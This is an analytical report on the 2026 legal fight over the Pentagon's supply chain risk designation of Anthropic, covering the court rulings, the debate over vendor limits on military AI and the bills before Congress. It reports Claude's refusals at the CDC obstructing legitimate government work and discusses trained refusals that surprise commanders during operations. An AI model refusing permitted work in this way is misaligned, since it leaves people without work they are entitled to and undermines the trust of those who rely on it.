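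It also leaves open how far contractors have gone in removing Anthropic's products. Mondaq explains that they have to exclude the products only after a contracting officer directs them to in writing, and only from work on the contract concerned. A company could stop using Claude to write missile software and still use it in its accounts department. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. A victory for Anthropic could lift the exclusion but would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

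There is little evidence on whether the military lost anything by switching. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and offered no measurements. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models. Giving the old and new models the same intelligence reports and counting the errors in each would be a useful test, but the Pentagon has not published one.

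## What the government can do to a vendor that refuses

When Anthropic rejected the "all lawful purposes" clause, the Pentagon turned to the company's competitors. It also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, using powers that Congress created mainly to counter sabotage. Two courts have since disagreed about whether it could.

### From buying elsewhere to compelling supply

The government's mildest response to a refusal is to give the work to another vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled for Anthropic on most points, still called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon can also cancel an existing contract, usually without accusing the vendor of anything, and the vendor may bid for the next one.

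Debarment is a harsher measure that bars a company from new contracts across the government, generally for up to three years. The government needs a cause, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract, and declining to sell on the government's terms is not normally one. It must also give the company notice and a chance to respond.

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and order other contractors to keep the supplier's products out of their work on those contracts. Without the designation, a vendor that has lost its own contract could still sell through an integrator such as Palantir. The designation requires no past misconduct, because it concerns what might happen.

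The most coercive option is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine and up to a year in prison.

It is unclear whether the government could use the act to remove the restrictions on an AI model. The rules that implement the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and the government could reply that the phrase refers to terms like price and delivery, not usage policies. An order to train a new model with fewer refusals would be harder to defend, since suppliers may also reject orders for products they don't sell. But the Pentagon might not have needed a new model, because the limits on its use of Claude were contractual. The government never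 issued Anthropic an order under the act, so no court has ruled on the question.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 27 February, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the models unsafe or insecure. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave this account of the meeting to the California court, and the government did not dispute it.

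These threats are hard to reconcile. Forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying a product would leave the danger in place and give the company a new grievance, though a government could reasonably believe both that the product is vital and that its maker is unreliable.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced his ban on Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to make the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which rents computing power to both the Pentagon and Anthropic, to stop doing business with one of them.

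Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argued that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his statutory authority. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for the ban on all commercial activity, but he had not withdrawn it by late August.

The written justification came after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated Monday, 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The only earlier supporting document was a contractor's preliminary report of 26 February, and the California court found no evidence of the alleged risks in it. Anthropic received notice under two separate statutes on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) told the federal appeals court in Washington that it did not receive the determination under one of them until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

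### Two statutes with different tests

Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that global suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. A 2018 act gave every federal agency a similar power, codified at 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*).

| Element | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The secretary of defense and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
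| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more generally, including cloud services |
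| Internal advice | Consultation with procurement officials; Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless national security is urgent |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Much the same |
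| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

The wording matters most for a vendor that acts openly. Suppose a vendor announces that its next model will refuse to rank human targets. This is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but the vendor is certainly "any person", and training a model to refuse might count as manipulating it.

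Reasonable arguments support either reading of § 4713. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, so "otherwise manipulate" could mean something hostile, like sabotage. If the phrase covered every kind of control, Congress would have had little reason to mention sabotage. But courts also usually assume that Congress means something different when it uses different words in similar laws. Section 4713 says "any person" where a similar law says "an adversary", which suggests that § 4713 is broader.

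The Pentagon used the urgent procedure under § 4713, which let it designate Anthropic before hearing the company's response. Yet it also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Pentagon's position makes some sense, because replacing software during a war takes time even if the danger is real. But it is less clear why new purchases could not have waited 30 days.

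### Two lawsuits

Section 4713 sends challenges directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| Date in 2026 | California: § 3252 and the directives of 27 February | Washington: § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
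| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation and the directives | |
| 2 April | The government appeals; the parties later pause the appeal to await the Washington ruling | |
| 8 April | | The court declines to suspend the designation but speeds up the case |
| 19 May | | The court hears oral argument |
| 3 June | | The Pentagon reaffirms the designation, and Anthropic challenges that decision too |
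| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

In their April order, the judges in Washington gave more weight to the danger of managing the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. They did not decide who was right, and they acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

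### The disputed evidence of unreliability

According to Michael's memorandum, the risk grew during the negotiations as Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then allegedly asked for a role in approving operations, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally questioned a military use of Claude. In court, the government also relied on Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

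The government said these refusals had damaged its trust in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it had worked promptly to fix them, but the issue was only "almost resolved" in its emails with Michael, which began in December, so the repair took some time. The incident is reasonable evidence that a vendor's safety training can obstruct legitimate government work, but weak evidence of sabotage, because the refusals came from the commercial version of Claude and the Pentagon was already using a version with fewer restrictions.

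The accounts of the military operation differ more. Michael's memorandum accused "Anthropic leadership" of questioning, during active operations, a use that the company's terms clearly allowed. In a later statement to the court, he said the accusation referred to a comment one unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software supplier. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

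Steptoe says the appeals court relied on a warning that a potential operation would violate Anthropic's terms. That warning seems to conflict with Amodei's statement, but both could be true if the parties were discussing a hypothetical case in the negotiations. Whether such a warning counts against a vendor depends largely on whether the law requires hostile intent.

### The California judgment of 27 August

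Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. To win, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have defended itself by proving that it would have done the same even if Anthropic had not spoken.

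Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. But Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's restrictions for about two years and given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

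The timing is less conclusive than it may seem. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms, and the threat was conditional on the contract. This supports the government's claim that it was reacting to the refusal itself, although Amodei had already published an essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January, and the press had reported the dispute. But the government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, and the refusal alone is a weaker explanation for the designation.

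Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin decided that this more lenient test did not apply, because a customer has no power to ban its other suppliers from dealing with a company it dislikes. She added that the government would have lost even under that test.

She also found a violation of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. A damaging label triggers this right when it comes with the loss of a legal benefit, here the chance to compete for government work. Without a real emergency, the Pentagon should have given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to answer them before it acted. Anthropic could then have corrected the central mistake in Michael's memorandum, the claim that the company could alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim, saying real-time access was not its "true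 concern".

Lin concluded that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. In his letters to six congressional committees, Hegseth did not discuss less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although a Pentagon rule assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office that responsibility, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

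Lin set aside the designation under § 3252 and Hegseth's wider ban, and said she would issue an injunction in a separate order. The government may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed to the company's growth since the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her earlier order had blocked most of the measures. But the order did not cover the designation under § 4713, which remained in force, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could survive exclusion from Pentagon contracts and the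 larger threat was the ban on doing business with the Pentagon's suppliers.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. His point is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker justification for Hegseth's ban on private business, which the government stopped defending.

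### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit any large language model, as the government had conceded in California. Anthropic differed from other vendors in its restrictions and in the Pentagon's distrust of the company.

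Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. According to the Clearinghouse, the majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 act or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports some of the majority's reasoning, as quoted in Anthropic's petition. The majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and the Pentagon did not have to show malice.

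The majority also accepted that Anthropic's safety restrictions could compromise military operations, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On this reading, a vendor could pose a supply chain risk because it trained a model to refuse certain tasks, even if it did so openly and for good reasons. An unexpected refusal could endanger soldiers whatever the vendor's motive. But every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, so the reading could also apply to OpenAI and Google. Exclusion must still be necessary, but that limit may be weak if judges also defer to the Pentagon on necessity.

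The majority treated the missing steps before the designation as harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about § 3252, relying partly on the D.C. Circuit's own earlier cases. One of them, decided five weeks before the Anthropic ruling, concerned the Pentagon's labelling of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". The court said in that case that it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond would have made no difference.

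The two decisions might be compatible. If § 4713 covers openly declared restrictions, Anthropic had already admitted the most important fact, and correcting the Pentagon's mistake about access to Claude might have changed little. But on Lin's reading, the central issue was the risk of covert sabotage, so the mistake mattered a great deal.

The courts' disagreement about the statutes is therefore easier to explain than their disagreement about retaliation. The majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views. The April order had already described the company's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin also reviewed broader measures, including the ban on private business, which are easier to see as punishment than excluding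 one supplier from Pentagon contracts.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, most likely arguing that Anthropic did not meet the act's definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that it did, but this is probably an error, since that would have been a reason to agree with the majority. At the May hearing she had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision and saw no evidence of malice, and Anthropic's petition cites her dissent in its favour. She is also a Republican appointee, so the judges did not split along party lines.

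### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic has petitioned for either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. It argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers practically every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's notice procedure, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process decisions, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

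Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* by Foretek (2026). The America First Policy Institute opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. Foretek also reported that the government argued on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. That position is hard to defend because the court called the questions "novel and difficult" in April.

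The full court did not appear to have decided by 4 December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are only modest evidence without a count of the similar requests the court refused.

Anthropic could win in court and still be excluded. When the D.C. Circuit has found only procedural errors in such designations, it has usually sent them back to the agency without cancelling them. The Pentagon could then redo the procedure and reach the same result. It has already reaffirmed the designation once, on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). A ruling that § 4713 requires hostile intent, or that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation,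 would give Anthropic more lasting protection.

In California, the government's April appeal concerned only Lin's temporary order, which her final judgment has replaced. The government ordinarily has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, but whether it has done so is unclear.

### What a vendor may still do

Neither ruling obliges a vendor to sell to the Pentagon or to accept an "all lawful purposes" clause. A vendor may propose its own restrictions, and the Pentagon may accept them, as it did with Anthropic for about two years. But after the September ruling, a vendor that insists on restrictions could lose its subcontracting work as well as the contract it is negotiating.

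The California judgment better protects the vendor's other business. The Pentagon cannot use § 3252 to stop its suppliers from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military, or to ban Anthropic from other agencies. However, § 4713 gives every agency head a similar power over that agency's own purchases. If the health department decided that a model's refusals endangered its work, it could use the same reasoning to try to exclude the vendor.

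The September ruling will also probably matter more than Lin's decision in future disputes. Challenges under § 4713 go to the D.C. Circuit, so its interpretation will govern them unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's decision does not bind other courts, and the Pentagon can avoid her reading of § 3252 by relying on § 4713 alone.

Vendors can still criticise the government, and the September ruling does not appear to permit officials to punish them for it. But retaliation may be hard to prove when a company publicly explains why it refuses a contract term, because officials can say they were reacting to the refusal, not the explanation. Anthropic had unusually good evidence, including a memorandum that listed its conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation, but a more careful official could leave that reason out.

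## Who should decide which military uses are off-limits

The courts have ruled on what the Pentagon may do to a vendor that insists on limits, but not on who should set them. Hegseth and his supporters want the executive branch to decide alone. Anthropic wants vendors to be free to exclude some uses from what they sell, and many lawmakers and researchers want Congress to write the rules.

### The argument for leaving it to the government

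*How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying in January that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Emil Michael argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it uses AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.

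Their main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can impeach a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The America First Policy Institute argued in its brief in the Washington case that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

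The other argument is about soldiers' safety. A defence official told reporters that Michael had asked Dario Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Whoever is right, such a missile can arrive in about half an hour, so it would be reckless to make the defence depend on a company answering the phone. But if Anthropic had already allowed missile defence, the example is a poor argument against the two bans the company kept.

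Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. If so, the bans would have restricted it little at the time, although it could reasonably want to keep those uses available for a future war.

### How well the law and elections restrain the Pentagon

An "all lawful purposes" clause protects the public only as well as the law does. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that the disputed uses may be unlawful. Analysing Americans' personal data on a large scale could violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the question. If Toh is right, the clause already excludes some of what Anthropic wanted to ban. But a secret programme might never come before a court that could enforce that limit.

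Toh added that monitoring a target abroad also picks up messages to and from people in the United States. Legislators allowed this collection and the purchase of brokers' data separately, and they may never have considered what a model could find by combining the two sources.

Secrecy weakens the argument from accountability, because voters cannot punish a decision they don't know about. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to Greenberg Traurig, which changes who will oversee the Pentagon. But people voted on many issues, and they had not seen the report on the Minab school strike. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, says oversight will be his party's top priority there and will include contracts awarded to private companies. The Pentagon's claim to answer to the public will be more convincing if the committee sees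 the AI contracts.

Elections also do not protect people abroad, who face most of the danger from US strikes. Vendor limits do not protect them either. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

### The argument for vendor limits

Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons rests partly on the vendor's expertise. A vendor knows how it trained the model, runs its own tests and hears about failures from many customers. If Anthropic discovered that Claude often confuses clinics with barracks in translated reports, selling the model for choosing targets without disclosing this would be irresponsible.

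But the military knows things about reliability that the vendor doesn't. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Maven was recognising objects, not writing text, but a language model's accuracy also depends on its input. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so it cannot measure how often Claude answers them incorrectly.

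Deciding how many errors are acceptable is also a policy choice. Software that finds 60 per cent of tanks would be a terrible basis for bombing a town, but it might help decide where to send a reconnaissance drone. A vendor's expertise therefore gives it a strong claim to warn the customer and publish error rates, and a weaker claim to make the final decision. Amodei's objection to surveillance depends even less on technical knowledge, since it is largely an argument that privacy law is out of date.

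A company can also defend its limits without claiming any special knowledge, because it is free to decline work. Much of Anthropic's support in court concerns this freedom and what the government may do to a company that uses it. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four associations argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding. They warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. Many of their members sell to the government and use Claude, so they have money at stake. In their summary of the argument, the associations do not claim that vendors should decide how armed forces fight. After the September ruling, CCIA, one of the four, repeated the complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic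 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract and that going further was a needless escalation. On that view, the Pentagon decides what it needs and the vendor decides what it will supply, and they end the contract if they can't agree.

The main objection to vendor limits is that they could give a few executives power over national defence. People who welcome Anthropic's bans might object if a company they distrust had the same power. Elon Musk, who was not elected, affected a Ukrainian attack by refusing to activate Starlink near Crimea. Vendors can also drop their limits when it suits them, as Google did in 2025.

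Vendor limits may also miss much of the surveillance they aim to prevent. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations asked how Anthropic would know if data brokers or companies that run licence plate readers had built their products on Claude. The government could then buy the results without using Claude itself. She said AI companies that oppose mass surveillance should support much stronger privacy laws.

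### Limits before signing and halts during an operation

Many objections to a "vendor veto" apply much more strongly to a company that stops a system during an operation than to one that announces its terms in advance.

| Objection | Limit that the vendor announces before signing | Halt during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers may lose a tool they depend on | Weak if the Pentagon can plan around the limit or buy elsewhere | Very strong |
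| Nobody elected the company | Moderate: the company limits its own product, and officials can reject the terms | Strong: the company overrides a decision that officials have made |
| The company doesn't know the facts of the operation | Moderate: a general rule needs fewer facts, but the vendor may misjudge its effects | Strong: the facts are secret and there is little time |
| The rule may not suit an unforeseen case | Strong | Weaker, because the company could consider the particular case |

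Exceptions help with unforeseen cases, but they make an advance limit more like a halt. The Pentagon can plan for an absolute ban, but if the vendor might grant an exception by telephone, commanders may come to count on its answer. It would be safer to write an emergency exception into the contract, such as one that allows any defence against an incoming missile.

Refusals that a vendor trains into a model also fall between the two. The vendor makes the decision months earlier, but a soldier may discover it only when the model declines to help. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon worried that such a refusal could lead to deaths during active operations. Commanders can prepare for a refusal that the vendor has disclosed and the Pentagon has tested, much as they can for a limit in the contract, but one that neither side expected can do as much damage as a deliberate halt.

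Anthropic's two bans were limits of the first kind. The company had announced them and had no technical means to stop Claude during an operation, so the strongest objections in the table don't apply to them. But a limit announced in advance can still cause trouble if the military comes to depend on the product. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms, changed its mind, and then needed about seven months to remove Claude.

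Congress has shown some concern that contractors could halt military systems. An earlier annual defence bill reserved a missile-defence function for federal employees and the armed forces, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The provision appeared to be a response to companies that hoped to own such a system and license it to the Pentagon. Their plan had raised fears that a contractor could restrict the system or shut it off. The article notes that the bill did not address the same subscription model in surveillance and targeting software, including Maven.

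### Whether competition makes a refusal pointless

One vendor's refusal prevents a use only if no other vendor can and will do the work. By late February, officials were saying that the other leading AI companies had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted it for classified work. In June the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn declaration that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war. According to Just Security, these workflows helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Grok's contribution could have been anything from summarising reports to ranking targets, but the declaration indicates that Claude was not the only model available for such work.

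Extra suppliers make it much harder for refusals to block a use. If each of four equally capable vendors had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, and decided independently, all four would refuse about 6 per cent of the time. With eight vendors, the figure would be 0.4 per cent. Actual vendors do not decide independently. The designation of Anthropic probably makes other vendors less willing to refuse, while a shared industry standard or a large employee protest could lead several to refuse together.

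Competition also weakens the claim that vendor limits endanger democratic control, because a vendor the Pentagon can easily replace has little power over defence policy. A refusal may work if the vendor is hard to replace, but then the worry about private power is justified. Critics therefore cannot fully rely on both the objection that refusals are ineffective and the objection that they give vendors too much power, although which objection is stronger can change as rivals catch up or fall behind.

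The government can depend less on any one vendor by buying from several, as the Pentagon did in May. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon to award contracts competitively when it buys from major cloud, data and AI model providers, and would protect the government's rights to its own data, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*. This would limit a vendor's power without punishing it for the terms it sets.

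Even if another company takes the contract, a refusal can draw public attention to the disputed use. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* links the new bills in Congress to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although some of their ideas, such as a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, date from at least 2023. A company may also refuse simply because it doesn't want to take part, and that reason holds even if a competitor is willing to do the work.

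### What the 2026 bills would require

Rosen, Toh and Duffy argue that contracts cannot replace public rules. Rosen notes that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on their safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. Legislators can hold hearings with witnesses from outside the Pentagon and the industry, and apply one rule to every vendor. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for such rules in the annual defence authorisation act. In April, a coalition of faith leaders asked Congress to require meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons.

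In a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described in its *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. But leaving them entirely to AI is an extreme alternative, and the question did not cover whether Congress, the Pentagon or vendors should set the rule.

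The main measures differ in what they ban and how easily the Pentagon could avoid the ban.

| Measure | Human control | Domestic surveillance | Exceptions or flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and AI launch or detonation of nuclear weapons | Bans certain uses of AI to monitor or target people in the United States | The defence secretary may waive the ban on autonomous lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system makes no more errors than a human operator |
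| HALO Act (Schiff) | Gives a human commander the final say and makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Bans some uses of AI for mass surveillance | The accountable commander can cover a whole class of engagements |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Requires senior written approval for high-consequence uses, including target recommendations; bars most fully autonomous weapons | Bars AI surveillance of Americans | Normally 15 days' notice to Congress before a new category of use, but up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances |
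| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Sorts systems by how much human judgment they need | Less specific than the other Democratic proposals | Can exempt continuously supervised weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable", if Congress does not object |
| Senate defence bill, S.4784 | Requires "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and includes the same bans on autonomous and nuclear weapons as Slotkin's bill | Bans certain domestic surveillance, in less specific terms than other proposals | No waiver of the bans |
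| House defence bill, H.R.8800 | Orders an update of Directive 3000.09 that covers human intervention and decision support | No comparable ban reported | Leaves most details to the Pentagon |

The table draws on Just Security, Liang, U.S. Senate text, Gizmodo and NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Some Republicans also support legislation. Senator Tom Cotton joined Mark Kelly on a bill to study how AI affects the skills of military personnel. A bipartisan House bill by Beyer and Barrett would write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

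The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions must remain under human control "regardless of the merits" of deciding with AI. But the bill's waiver for autonomous weapons depends on those merits, since it compares the system's error rate with a human's. Even at an equal error rate, AI could lead to far more mistakes if it lets forces select more targets. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. At a 5 per cent error rate, that would mean about 50 wrong targets instead of five.

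The Senate defence bill defines "ultimate human responsibility", whereas Directive 3000.09 leaves "appropriate" judgment undefined. Under the bill, commanders or operators must be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, ensure it complies with the law, and understand the weapon's operational context. Staff must also train to question and override AI outputs. But the bill does not appear to set a minimum time for each decision. The officer with 90 seconds per target might still meet the standard, and so might the commander who sends drones after lorries in an area she has chosen and can call them back.

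Just Security similarly criticizes the Senate proposals for not establishing how much time, information and independence a person needs for oversight to work. The outright bans also leave out most decision-support systems. Gillibrand's bill goes furthest in requiring senior approval for them, while the House bill would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force.

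None of the measures creates a new independent regulator for military AI. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check whether systems work against adaptive enemies in realistic conditions. That office could supply the technical judgment that vendors claim to have, and Congress could decide which uses to allow. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

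### Vendors' restrictions and the state of the legislation

The 2026 proposals for human control do not appear to settle whether a vendor may keep limits stricter than the law, so a vendor that wanted such limits would still have to negotiate them.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to the issue for intelligence agencies. One section specifies that it does not authorise their staff to direct a vendor to "alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint", according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). This limit only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority. It also concerns viewpoints, so it would probably not protect a vendor whose model refuses to rank targets.

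Gillibrand's bill addresses the opposite danger, that someone tampers with a model the military relies on. Its "covered incidents" include unauthorised changes to safety filters and to the mechanisms for updating models. Such a rule could meet part of the Pentagon's concern about secret changes while still letting vendors state their limits openly.

The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. On 14 July, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest against the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions have. As of 17 November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact it before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic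 committee leaders will start again. Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

Even a clear law might not restrain the Pentagon. War on the Rocks argues that Congress has failed to defend limits it wrote, and that the administration has disputed Congress's authority or refused to follow its directions. Congress can respond only if it finds out what happened. The previous annual defence act helps a little by requiring the Pentagon to report when it waives its safeguards for autonomous weapons, according to Toh.

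Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers. If that protection covered contractors' staff and gave them a lawful way to report classified information, a vendor's engineer who saw a forbidden use could alert a congressional committee without having to tell the company's executives.
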